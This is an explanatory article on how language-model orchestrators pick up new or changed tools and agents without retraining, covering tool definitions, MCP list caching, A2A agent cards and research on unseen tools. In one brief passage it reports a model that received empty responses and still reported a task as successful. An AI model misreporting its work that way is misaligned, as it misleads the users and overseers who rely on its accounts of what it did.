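# Adding New Tools and Agents to a Deployed Language-Model Orchestrator Without Full Retraining

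## What does an orchestrator know about its tools, and where is that knowledge kept?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training and normally doesn't change once customers are using the model. To let the model do more than write, such as look up an order, send an email or run code, developers connect it to tools, which are functions, services or programs that it can call with arguments. Some developers also connect it to agents, which are other models, often with their own tools, that take over whole subtasks. An orchestrator is a language model that decides which tools to call and which agents to delegate to, and combines the results.

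Tools change far more often than an orchestrator's weights do. The owner of a payment service can add a function on Monday and remove it on Friday, after the orchestrator's training has ended. How well the orchestrator handles these changes depends largely on where the information about the tool is stored and how soon an edit to it reaches the model. "Knowledge" here means any information, wherever it is stored, that affects which calls the model writes.

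### One refund, from request to reply

Take an invented example. An online shop runs an orchestrator that answers customers, and the shop's programmers have given it a tool for refunds. They define the tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds all or part of a card payment for one order. Use it only when the customer has reported a problem with a delivered order. It does not cancel orders that have not shipped.",
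  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1047"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to refund, in US dollars"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

A tool's definition consists of a name, a description and a schema. The description explains in prose what the tool does and when to use it. The schema lists the parameters and their types in a machine-readable form, so that ordinary software can check a call against it. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, asks for the same three parts and allows a set of example inputs as an optional fourth. The definition does not include the tool's code, and the model never receives it. According to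 Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the schema beforehand and the result afterwards.

A customer now writes that order A-1047 arrived with a cracked mug and asks for $18.50 back. The shop's software sends the model this message together with the definition of `issue_refund`. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, OpenAI's software inserts definitions into the system message (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) in a syntax the models were trained on. Definitions placed there are "in context", meaning they are part of the text the model reads for the current request. OpenAI bills for them and counts them against the limit on how much a model can read at once.

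Having read all this, the model either answers or writes a call. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude generally writes a call when the request matches a tool's description and the answer is not already in context. The call is a short structured text containing the tool's name and arguments, in this case order A-1047, amount 18.50 and reason "damaged". If the customer had left out the order number, the model might have asked for it or guessed. Anthropic warns that its Sonnet models in particular may guess, for example by filling in New York when a user asks about the weather without naming a place.

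No money moves until the shop's program reads the call, checks it and runs the refund function. The program then sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far, the call and the result. The model writes either a reply to the customer or another call, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more calls. Providers run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, where the cycle works the same way but is mostly hidden from the shop.

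The program sends the tool definitions with every request. If a programmer rewrites the description of `issue_refund`, the next request includes the new text without any change to the model's weights. Most ways of adding a tool without full retraining rely on this.

### Four places where the knowledge can sit

The model's weights store its general ability to read a tool definition and write a valid call, and they can also store knowledge of particular tools. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own published definitions for running shell commands, editing files and a few other common jobs, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same things. Changing what the weights store requires training the model, which usually only its developer can do, and the change arrives with a new version. Mistakes in the weights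 are the hardest to correct because nobody can edit them line by line. A model that learned an outdated version of a public service's interface may keep writing calls in that form until something in its context corrects it. Teams that use another company's model also don't control when it is upgraded. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists model upgrades as a source of drift in agent systems, since the same prompt can produce differently formatted output after an upgrade.

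The shop's programmers control the context directly, and an edit takes effect at the next request. But when the text there is wrong, the model has little to check it against. If the description omits that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, the model will write a call for a $300 refund, and only the program or the payment service can stop it. Adding one sentence to the description fixes this. The context is also limited in size, so a large company's full set of definitions may not fit, or may leave too little room for the task.

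Knowledge about tools is also kept in the catalogue, the full set of tools and agents available at a given time. A company may publish its catalogue through a registry, a service that software can query for tools and their descriptions. Each tool's owner edits its entry, and that owner may be a different company from the shop. How quickly an edit reaches the orchestrator depends on how the two are connected. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the shop's program asks a tool server for its current list. In the revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced for July, the program may keep a copy of that list for as long as the server permits. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets five minutes, and a server can also notify subscribed programs as soon as its list changes.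 An error in a catalogue entry reaches every orchestrator that reads it. An entry can also become wrong without being edited. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) points out that a description can be accurate when written and go out of date once someone updates the code. The paper compared code and descriptions at a single date, so it could not detect this fault.

An orchestrator also keeps knowledge about its tools in stored notes and skills. A note might record that the payment service rejects refunds on orders older than 90 days. A skill is a written procedure for a kind of task, such as handling a damaged delivery. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a general rule about who qualifies for an express replacement. A programmer's fixed rule can write these entries, as can the model itself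 through a memory tool or a policy trained to manage memory. Notes can therefore change within minutes, often with no human reading them first. Du warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing, and that one bad entry can spoil many later steps because the agent's decisions shape what it writes down next.

Only the weights and the context directly affect what the model does. A registry entry or stored note has no effect until the program copies it into the context, and that copy may be out of date. These sources can also contradict each other. A tool's definition may ask for `amount` in cents while a note written last month, before the unit changed, gives it in dollars. If both appear in the same request, nothing in the call cycle determines which one the model follows.

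### Why retraining cannot keep up

Schlapbach (2026) notes in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* that older booking assistants learned a fixed set of domains and fields from their training data, so connecting a new restaurant service typically meant collecting and labelling new conversations and training again. With Google's 2019 Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, models instead received a plain-language description of each service at the moment of use, so a single model could handle services that were not in its training data.

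The old approach would work less well today because there are so many tools. Stein, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), analysed 177,436 tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, or roughly 2,500 a week. An orchestrator needs only a small fraction of them, but the ones it needs keep changing. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. They also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Those are public servers on an open hosting platform, and many of the failures look more like botched updates than deliberate withdrawals,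 so a bank's internal catalogue may well be more stable. Even if its tools changed much more slowly, they would still change faster than the orchestrator could be retrained.

If the shop retrained its orchestrator for every new tool, it would need example calls, which nobody has on the day a tool appears. It would also have to pay for a training run and test the whole system again, and if the run took longer than a week, the catalogue would already have changed. Training on new tasks can also damage skills the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve agents after their initial training, lists this risk and the computation required as the main drawbacks of changing an agent's weights. Changing the tools, memory and helper models around a frozen agent takes less computation and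 lets a developer upgrade each piece separately, but according to the survey, the frozen agent's own abilities limit what the system can do.

Training is a bad way to store the current list of tools, but it can make a model better at reading tool definitions in general. OpenAI also suggests fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) for developers with very many functions or difficult tasks.

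### What can change

The refund tool can change in at least five ways. The table assumes that the orchestrator is still working from the old definition.

| Change | Example | What the orchestrator meets |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The shop introduces `issue_store_credit` | No error. It keeps refunding cards, unaware of the alternative |
| New name | `issue_refund` becomes `refund_payment` | An error: no such tool |
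| New parameters | `currency` becomes compulsory | An error that, with luck, names the missing field |
| Removal | Staff now handle all refunds by hand | An error: no such tool, and no replacement to find |
| New behaviour, same interface | The service starts reading `amount` as cents | No error. The customer gets about 18 cents |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification separates errors reported in a tool's result, such as a date in the wrong format, from protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool. It advises programs to show the model errors from tool results so that it can correct itself, and describes recovery from protocol errors as less likely.

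Reworded descriptions belong on the list too, even where the function stays the same. In the servers that Liu and colleagues studied, edits to tool descriptions and additions of new tools were the most common changes in published packages. Changes to hosted servers tended to be smaller, such as a reworded parameter or a new optional one, probably because their owners wanted to keep a live service running. All these changes are generally called interface drift, though usage varies. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) reserves the term for benign changes that leave the tool's meaning intact, such as renamed parameters, revised descriptions and longer lists of tools. The wider sense includes changed behaviour, and the case of the 18 cents is a good reason to prefer it.

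A tool's parameters can change in several ways while it does the same job. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested four kinds of change on 400 queries, with the new schema included in the tool's description: a different input form (a date split into year, month and day), a different structure, different units, and different allowed values. Changes to allowed values caused the least trouble and changes to units the most, because a model could choose the right tool and form a valid call but still convert the number incorrectly. A switch from dollars to cents is therefore risky even when the tool's owner documents it.

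An unannounced switch is worse. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from faulty tools far less often than explicit errors. The stakes are also rising, since Stein found that tools which directly modify the outside world, as `issue_refund` does, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use during the study period.

### Describing an agent instead of a tool

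Now suppose the shop wants to hand whole returns cases to a delivery company's agent. The agent will question the customer, look at photographs, book a courier and report back, perhaps two days later. The A2A Project, which develops Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, contrasts agents with tools in *A2A and MCP*. A tool typically takes structured input, behaves predictably and finishes in one exchange, while an agent plans, keeps track of a task over many turns and behaves less predictably.

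An agent therefore needs a different kind of description. Under A2A, an agent advertises itself with an "agent card". The card specified in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* must include a name, a description, a version number, the addresses where other software can reach the agent, and a list of skills. (These skills are advertised abilities, not the stored procedures described earlier.) Each skill has a prose description and keywords, and may include example requests and the types of media it accepts, but it has no list of parameters. Google Cloud defines a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at". This is in effect the owner's estimate of the agent's competence, and a program can't check it the way it checks a call against a schema.

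If the orchestrator omits `order_id` from a refund call, software can reject the call before any money moves, but a returns agent that receives a vague request will probably accept it and do something. The agent's owner can also replace its underlying model or instructions without changing anything on its card except perhaps the version number. Some developers wrap an agent as a tool with a single free-text parameter, called something like `task`. The orchestrator can then call the agent like any other tool, but validating the call against the schema confirms only that some text arrived.

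## Why can a model use a tool it never met in training?

The shop now adds `issue_store_credit`, with a one-line description: "Adds credit to a customer's account, to spend on a later order." This is an unseen tool, meaning one that did not appear in the orchestrator's training. A customer writes, "Don't bother with the money, I'd rather pick out another mug." To make the right call, the model has to infer which ability the request needs (value to spend later, instead of cash back) and match it to a description in its context. The model has already learned to connect "pick out another" with "spend on a later order" from its training text, and how to write a call from practice with other tools, so the definition only has to supply the details of this tool.

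*Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (Müller, 2025) includes some of the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote while choosing among tools, which shows it matching requests to tool descriptions. When asked about growth in last quarter's sales figures, the model noted that the request called for finding trends in numbers and picked a tool named Data Analyzer because its description mentioned that. In one run, the same tool had just failed on a similar request, but the model attributed the failure to chance and chose it again. When Müller replaced the names and descriptions with "Action 1", "Action 2" and "Action 3", the model had nothing to match and guessed that Action 1 was a general-purpose tool. A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it reaches a choice, but here the choices also changed when the text did.

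A correct call to a well-known weather service proves little about whether a model can use an unfamiliar tool, because the model may remember how developers usually call that service. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that with an unseen tool the model must rely on understanding the documentation, since it has no memorised call patterns. A fair test therefore needs tools whose use the model cannot have memorised. Researchers have obtained them by holding services out of training, renaming existing commands, and waiting for companies to release new tools.

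### Dialogue systems that read a schema

The idea is older than today's chat models. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has 45 simulated services in 20 domains. Each service lists its intents (things a user may want done, such as sending money) and slots (the details needed, such as the amount and the receiver), with a short description of each. Schlapbach points out that an intent corresponds to a tool in the Model Context Protocol, and the required slots to its required parameters.

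Rastogi and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, to turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their system combined the description embeddings with an embedding of the latest exchange to predict the user's intent and the value of each slot. The same weights could serve a flight service that asks for the number of stops and another that asks only whether the flight is direct.

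*SGD-QA* (2021) reports that 78% of the dataset's test portion comes from services absent from training. Rastogi and colleagues' system identified the right intent in about 91% of user turns, performing well on both seen and unseen services. It got every slot right in only about 25% of turns and did worse on unseen services, mainly because their slot values more often contained words it had not seen. Choosing the function was easier than filling in its arguments, as it still is for much newer models.

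By 2022, researchers disagreed about how best to present a new service to a model. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, argued that developers name things too inconsistently for names to be useful. They replaced names with descriptions and reported better transfer to unseen tasks. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Show, Don't Tell*, instead dropped the descriptions and gave the model one short annotated conversation per service. With this example, the largest version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, got every slot right in 86.4% of turns on unseen services, against 85.2% and 83.3% for two systems that read descriptions. The gap was wider for the smallest version, with 250 million parameters, which scored 78.2% and 76.3% over the whole test set with two kinds of example, and 72.6% and 72.9% with descriptions.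 Gupta, Lee and colleagues suspected that small models are worse at working out an unfamiliar slot from a description alone.

Examples also misled the model at times. When the only event type in the example was "music", the model labelled a request for a Broadway show as music.

### Documentation against demonstrations

T5 had to train on the dialogue dataset before it could do this. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether general chat models could manage with no further training. At the time, most people taught such models a tool by putting a few solved examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt. Hsieh and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and added or removed the tools' documentation, mostly using gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT.

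The experiments covered six tasks. Three were existing tests with between 7 and 20 tools: science questions, arithmetic on tables, and true-or-false statements about pairs of images. With documentation and no demonstrations, the model did about as well as with 16 demonstrations on the tables and 12 on the image pairs, and slightly better on the science questions than with documentation plus 10 demonstrations. Compared with having neither, documentation alone raised its score from 84.13% to 92.69% on the tables and from zero to 63.40% on the image pairs. Two more tasks, image editing and video tracking, were unscored showcases in which the model combined newly released vision tools using only their documentation.

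The remaining task is the most relevant to unseen tools. Hsieh and colleagues took 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line interface and renamed them, so that `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. They then asked 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missing and unnecessary commands.

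| What the prompt contained | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.35 on average | 0.42 to 0.44 |

Demonstrations failed here because a handful of them cannot cover 200 commands and all their options. In one case the model had seen examples of copying data but none that set a port, so it wrote `-P`, the option a familiar Linux copying command uses. The documentation gave the correct option, `--port`.

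That probably explains most of the conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who wrote each longer example so that it used every slot of its service. A demonstration that shows everything a small service can do is at least as good as a description of it. The two also take similar effort, since an annotator needed about two hours to write examples for all 45 services and an hour and a half to write the descriptions. But nobody can write a complete set of examples for a large command-line interface, and its owner has usually already published the documentation.

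The renaming test has two weaknesses. First, its commands had new names but old functions, and gpt-3.5-turbo had very likely read plenty about Google Cloud, so the test measures whether a model can read a new interface to familiar abilities. Second, 0.45 is a poor score. Part of the shortfall may be due to the keyword search that picked some documentation for each question, because the documentation for all 200 commands didn't fit into the prompt. Scores rose with up to about 600 words of documentation, then fell. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the drop to the trouble models of the time had with long texts.

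### Tool choice as a bandit problem

Müller tries to explain in mathematical terms why descriptions help, by treating tool choice as a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". At each step *t* an agent receives a query, picks one of K tools, and learns only whether that tool succeeded (1) or failed (0). Each tool has a hidden probability of success for each query. The agent never finds out what the other tools would have done, so it has to try tools to learn about them, and trying a poor one has a cost. Regret is the running total of that cost:

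```
regret after T steps = sum over t = 1 … T of
    (success probability of the best tool for query t
     − success probability of the tool chosen at step t)
```

If the best tool for a query succeeds 95% of the time and the agent picks one that succeeds 56% of the time, that step adds 0.39 to the agent's total. The total does not grow while the agent always picks the best tool.

Müller uses a standard algorithm called LinUCB. It describes each pairing of a query and a tool by a list of numbers, called features, and learns one weight per feature. The weighted sum is its estimate of the chance of success. To this it adds a bonus that is larger for pairings unlike those it has tried, picks the tool with the highest total, and adjusts its weights after seeing the result. Müller ran the algorithm with two different lists of features:

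```
description features: [query embedding, description embedding,
                       similarity of the two, 1]
                       length = d_q + d_desc + 2

one-hot features:     [query embedding, tool identity, 1]
                       length = d_q + K + 1
```

Here `d_q` and `d_desc` are the lengths of the two embeddings. The tool identity is a "one-hot" code, a list of K digits that are all 0 except for a 1 in the tool's own position, so the third of six tools is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. This code contains nothing about what the tool does. Each new tool also adds a digit, whose weight must be learned from scratch.

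| Case | Description features | One-hot features |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's toy case: embeddings of length 2, 6 tools | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 |
| The same with a seventh tool | 6 | 10 |
| Embeddings of length 768, 10,000 tools | 768 + 768 + 2 = 1,538 | 768 + 10,000 + 1 = 10,769 |
| The same with one more tool | 1,538 | 10,770 |
| Embeddings of length 768, 30 tools | 1,538 | 768 + 30 + 1 = 799 |

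The length matters because the known upper bound on LinUCB's regret grows as d × σ × √T, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and σ combines the randomness of the results with the error from assuming that a weighted sum fits them. If σ is the same for both lists, the bound in the 10,000-tool case is about one-seventh as large with description features. Under Müller's theorem, description features give lower regret provided that their d × σ is smaller.

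The theorem compares only upper bounds on regret, so it does not prove that the regret itself is lower. A more practical problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that with embeddings of length 768, description features are the shorter list only when the catalogue has more than 769 tools, and the shop has far fewer.

For a small catalogue, the better argument is that tools share what the algorithm learns. A success with `issue_refund` raises the weights on the features its description shares with others, so the estimates for similar tools improve too, and a newly added tool starts with a sensible estimate. With one-hot codes, a result for one tool gives almost no information about another. Müller's theorem accounts for this, since features that fit the results better lower σ even when d stays the same.

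All of this concerns a small algorithm that keeps adjusting its weights as it works, unlike a deployed language model. According to Müller, guarantees for language models that learn from their context are a major open challenge. The idea that carries over is that a description puts a new tool into a form that existing weights can process.

### The changing-toolset experiment

Müller tested adaptation over 10,000 steps in four phases of 2,500, averaging over 15 random seeds. The first phase had four tools of two types. Müller removed one tool for the second phase, added a tool similar to an existing one for the third, and added a tool of a new type for the fourth, along with a new kind of query that needed it. With description features, regret ended at roughly 10 to 20, and the regret curve hardly moved when the tools changed. With one-hot features, regret passed 1,000.

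A gap of that size calls for a look at how Müller built the test, and three choices account for much of it. The tools were points in a two-dimensional space, and a formula set their chances of success:

```
chance of success = 0.45 + 0.40 × (query · tool embedding)
                    + 0.25 if the tool's type suits the query
                    (kept between 0.05 and 0.95)
```

The description features include the product of query and tool embedding from this formula as "similarity". The algorithm therefore received the main part of the answer as an input, and the descriptions were accurate by construction. Real descriptions can be vague, flattering or out of date, and the experiment did not test such cases.

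The one-hot algorithm also had a handicap unrelated to adding tools. Its estimate is a query part plus a tool part. The query part is the same for every tool, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares tools for a given query. Apart from the exploration bonus, the algorithm ranks the tools in the same order whatever the user asks, so it cannot represent that one tool suits refunds and another suits parcel tracking.

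Müller's companion experiment, with six tools that never changed, shows how much regret this causes. Three kinds of query alternated, and each had tools that succeeded 95% of the time. According to the formula, an agent that always used the best all-round tool would succeed about 95%, 56% and 13% of the time on the three kinds of query. Its regret would be about 0.40 per step, or roughly 4,000 over 10,000 steps. Müller reports regret of more than 1,000 for the one-hot algorithm in that experiment too, and about 1 for description features. So this baseline should have regret in the thousands even when nobody adds or removes tools.

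Finally, Müller's program erased everything the one-hot algorithm had learned whenever the number of tools changed. The paper presents this reset as a clear baseline and acknowledges that the old weights could be extended instead. But removing one tool is no reason to discard what was learned about the other three. In the second phase, with three tools left, the one-hot list had 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 features, the same number as the description list, yet its regret also climbed steeply there, so the number of features can't be the cause. A fairer comparison would use an algorithm that learns separate query weights for each tool and keeps them for the tools that remain. It would still start with no information about a new tool, so descriptions would very likely keep that advantage, though I would expect a much smaller gap than a hundredfold.

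### Index, name or description

Müller also tested a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the same kind of game. Its weights were fixed, and it learned only from the last 20 turns shown in its prompt. The tools appeared as numbers only, names only, descriptions only, or names with descriptions.

| Test | Turns | Trials | Highest total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated query, fixed tools | 10 | 5 | Names with descriptions, and names alone, about level |
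| Several queries, fixed tools | 50 | 5 | Names with descriptions, slightly ahead of names alone |
| One repeated query, changing tools | 35 | 7 | Names with descriptions |
| Changing queries and changing tools | 28 | 7 | Names alone |

Numbers alone did worst in every test. In the third test, a far better tool, SuperMath Solver, became available after turn 17, and the model switched to it fastest when it could read the description. Müller's discussion of these four tests gives no result for descriptions alone. In a separate search test on more than 10,000 tools, descriptions alone did worse than names with descriptions.

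The result for the fully changing case is surprising. Müller suggests that short names let the model adjust faster and leave less room for misreading. But the tools in that test had names like German Translator, City Weather and Python Code Assistant, to which a description can add very little. Luck could also explain the result. If each call succeeds 85% of the time, chance alone typically shifts the total of a 28-turn run by about 1.9 rewards and the average of seven runs by about 0.7, so a lead of a point or so would mean little. Müller's regret chart, which uses the underlying probabilities and so excludes the luck of individual rewards, shows the two conditions roughly level in this test.

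The charts also give conflicting results for the tests with fixed tools. In the main text, names alone come close to the best possible reward, but the appendix describes their regret as about as bad as that of bare numbers. Reward and regret should lead to nearly the same conclusion, so the value of names alone remains unclear. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also a small, fast model, and Google has since released several newer generations.

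More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, removed or added one piece of tool documentation at a time in simulated office tasks. With GPT-4o, removing the tool's name lowered the success rate in all three kinds of task they report in detail. Removing the description of the tool's function had opposite effects in a single agent and a multi-agent system. For 12 of the 17 pieces of information they tested, the direction of the effect differed among GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Müller's ranking for one model is therefore a poor guide to other models, although none of these results supports using bare numbers.

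### Tools newer than the model

The best recent evidence on unseen tools comes from functions that the file-storage company Box released in July 2025, after the training data of most current models at the time had ended. The functions organise content into shared "hubs". In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of Box, Slack, Google Calendar and the project tracker Linear. They gave nine models 224 tasks to carry out by writing code that called each service. A model's score was the share of expected changes it made to the service's data, but a task scored zero if the model also changed something it shouldn't have. Each model worked both with the relevant documentation and without any. Without documentation, it had only the service's name and address and had to work by trial and error.

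On the hub tasks, documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points (95% interval 9.8 to 30.8). On the other Box tasks, which mostly use functions that probably appeared in the models' training data, it added 3.4 points, and the interval included zero. The difference was largest for the two strongest models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 31.9 points on hub tasks and lost 1.0 on the rest, and Devstral gained 31.3 and lost 1.9. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, gained about equally on both (14.6 and 13.2), perhaps because it had retained less from training about the familiar functions. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on the hub tasks.

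In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub and put files in it. Without documentation, it tried Box's older Collections feature, received empty responses, and reported success anyway. With documentation, it called the hub functions and completed the task.

Across all four services, documentation raised the average score by only 2.4 points, and Pysklo and colleagues put the probability of any real gain at 73%. The share of tasks that models completed in full rose by 7.0 points, and the evidence for that gain is much stronger. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1 without documentation. A test built on famous services is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can learn a company's private tool from its definition, because so much of the score comes from memory and probing. The hub result is closer to that situation, but it rests on a subset of the 48 Box tasks, the nine models all date from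 2025, and a model that has never seen hubs may still know how Box designs its functions.

Documentation also changed the kinds of mistakes models made. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in 4,032 runs. With documentation, the share of runs with invented facts or functions fell by 21.2 percentage points, and models recovered from wrong parameters 21.3 points more often. Models chose the wrong function in only 0.5% of runs with documentation, but every run with that error failed.

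A model can understand a tool's definition and still use the tool incorrectly. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar file service in which `read` needs the identifier that `open` returned. Even with accurate documentation for both functions, a model can pass the wrong value to `read`. The paper proposes that the model try the tools in a sandbox and record what it observes before any real task. Training can make a model better at this. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026), a model that practised trying tools out improved most on unfamiliar ones. *LogT* (2026) also reports a vision model that could use an image-rotation tool absent from its training.

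Some tools have behaviour that their documentation leaves out, like the $200 approval limit in the earlier refund example. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests agents on such tools, and the agents did better when they called a tool repeatedly, watched the results and rewrote its documentation to match.

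## How does a new tool or agent reach a running orchestrator?

When the shop's own programmers write a tool, adding its definition to the context takes one edit to the shop's program. When another company writes it, the definition is copied several times before it reaches the context, and each copy can add a delay.

Suppose the payment company now offers `issue_refund` itself, so that all its merchants can use the same tool. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP's main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the shop's program that exchanges messages with servers.

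### From publication to first call

A programmer at the payment company writes an ordinary function and marks it as a tool. With MCP's Python library, it looks roughly like this:

```python
mcp = MCPServer("Payments")

@mcp.tool()
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refunds all or part of a card payment for one order."""
    ...
```

The library builds the definition from the code, using the function's name as the tool's name, the text in triple quotes as the description, and the types as the schema. Once the company deploys this version of the server, the server's tool list includes `issue_refund`, but no merchant has the new list yet.

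To get it, the shop's client sends the server a `tools/list` request. A shortened reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "issue_refund",
        "description": "Refunds all or part of a card payment for one order.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "order_id": {"type": "string"},
            "amount": {"type": "number"}
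          },
          "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The shop's program then converts the definition into the format its model provider expects (for Anthropic, MCP's `inputSchema` becomes `input_schema`) and includes it in the next request to the model. It may also have to rename the tool, because names only have to be unique within one server. If the delivery company's server also offers an `issue_refund`, the program needs to distinguish the two, for instance by adding a prefix to each name. MCP advises against using the server's own stated name as the prefix, since two servers can have the same one.

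When the model writes a call, the client passes it to the server as a `tools/call` request. If the refund needs a manager's approval, the server can return a request for more input instead of a result. The program then collects the approval and sends the call again with the answer attached.

The delay before the tool arrives depends mostly on when the client next fetches the tool list and whether the program adds new definitions to ongoing conversations.

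### Lists that are the same for everyone

The specification of 28 July 2026 changed how clients fetch lists. Before then, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of the features each supported. The server could also assign a session identifier that linked later requests, and its list of tools could vary between sessions.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, explains why they were a problem for orchestrators. A client could not assume that a list from one session was valid in another, so it had to fetch the list again for each session. ChatGPT, for example, started a session for every tool call. An orchestrator that starts 20 subagents (agents that each take on part of its task), all using the same 8 servers, would need 160 list requests, even if nothing on the servers had changed.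 Making sessions optional would not have helped, because a client can't know in advance which servers use them.

Under the new rules there is no handshake or session. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. In the example, the orchestrator fetches 8 lists, which all its subagents share. Servers must support `server/discover`, an optional request that a client can send first to check a server's supported versions and features. It doesn't find new servers, since the client must already have the server's address. The reply may also include the server's name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns clients not to rely on these for security, because the protocol does not verify them.

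A server's tool list may therefore no longer vary between connections, but it may still vary with the credentials sent with the request. The payment company can show `issue_refund` to a shop manager's account and leave it out for a trainee's. A new tool can then also appear when the trainee is given more permissions, even though nobody has published anything.

The rules also forbid a server from adding tools to the list as a side effect of another call. Previously, a payment server could wait to list `issue_refund` until the model had called `open_case`. Now it has to list both tools from the start, though `issue_refund` can require a case number that `open_case` returns. This makes lists easier to share, but a server with hundreds of specialised tools can no longer keep its list short by revealing them in stages.

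### How a change reaches the client

Three things can prompt a client to fetch a list again. One is a notice from the server. The client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request for notices about tools, and the server, if it supports them, sends one when its tool list changes. The notice doesn't contain the new list, so the client has to fetch it separately.

Notices alone were not enough. McCaffrey (2026) observes in *TTL for List Results* that many clients and servers have trouble keeping such streams open, and that even a client with a working stream cannot tell how stable a list is. A client can also miss a notice if its connection drops. If the client runs its server as a local process, the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions after the connection breaks, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) requires the client to subscribe again.

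The July specification therefore requires servers to give each list a lifetime, in a field called `ttlMs` ("time to live" in milliseconds). It works like the lifetimes that web browsers use for saved pages. The client may use its copy until the lifetime ends, and should then fetch a new one the next time it needs the list. If a notice arrives before the lifetime ends, the client should discard its copy.

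Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) also allows, but does not require, a client to fetch a new tool list immediately if a call fails unexpectedly because the tool doesn't exist or the parameters are wrong.

The `cacheScope` field controls who may share a copy. A "public" list is the same for every user, so a gateway between many users and the server can store one copy for all of them. If the list depends on the user's credentials, the server should mark it "private". If the server wrongly marks the manager's list as public, a gateway could show `issue_refund` to the trainee. The payment company must still check permissions when the call arrives.

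### An hour of staleness by design

A tool list's lifetime is an estimate, and the server may change its tools before that time runs out. Suppose the payment company gives its list a one-hour lifetime, as in a sample configuration from Model Context Protocol's documentation for PHP developers. If the client receives no notices, it could use an outdated list for up to an hour.

| Time | Event | Does the client offer `issue_refund` to the model? |
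|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The client fetches the list | Yes |
| 10:01 | The payment company withdraws the tool | Yes |
| 10:40 | A customer asks for a refund, the model writes the call, and the server returns an "unknown tool" error | Yes, unless the program now asks for a new list |
| 11:00 | The list's lifetime ends | Yes, until the client next needs the list |
| 11:02 | Another customer writes in, and the client fetches the list again | No |

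The client in this example offered a missing tool for an hour, even though everyone followed the specification. If a busy client fetches a new list as soon as the old one expires, and the withdrawal is equally likely to come at any moment, the average delay is half an hour.

Adding a tool at 10:01 would not produce an error, as the failed call at 10:40 does. A client that fetches again only after an error may therefore drop withdrawn tools quickly but be slow to pick up new ones.

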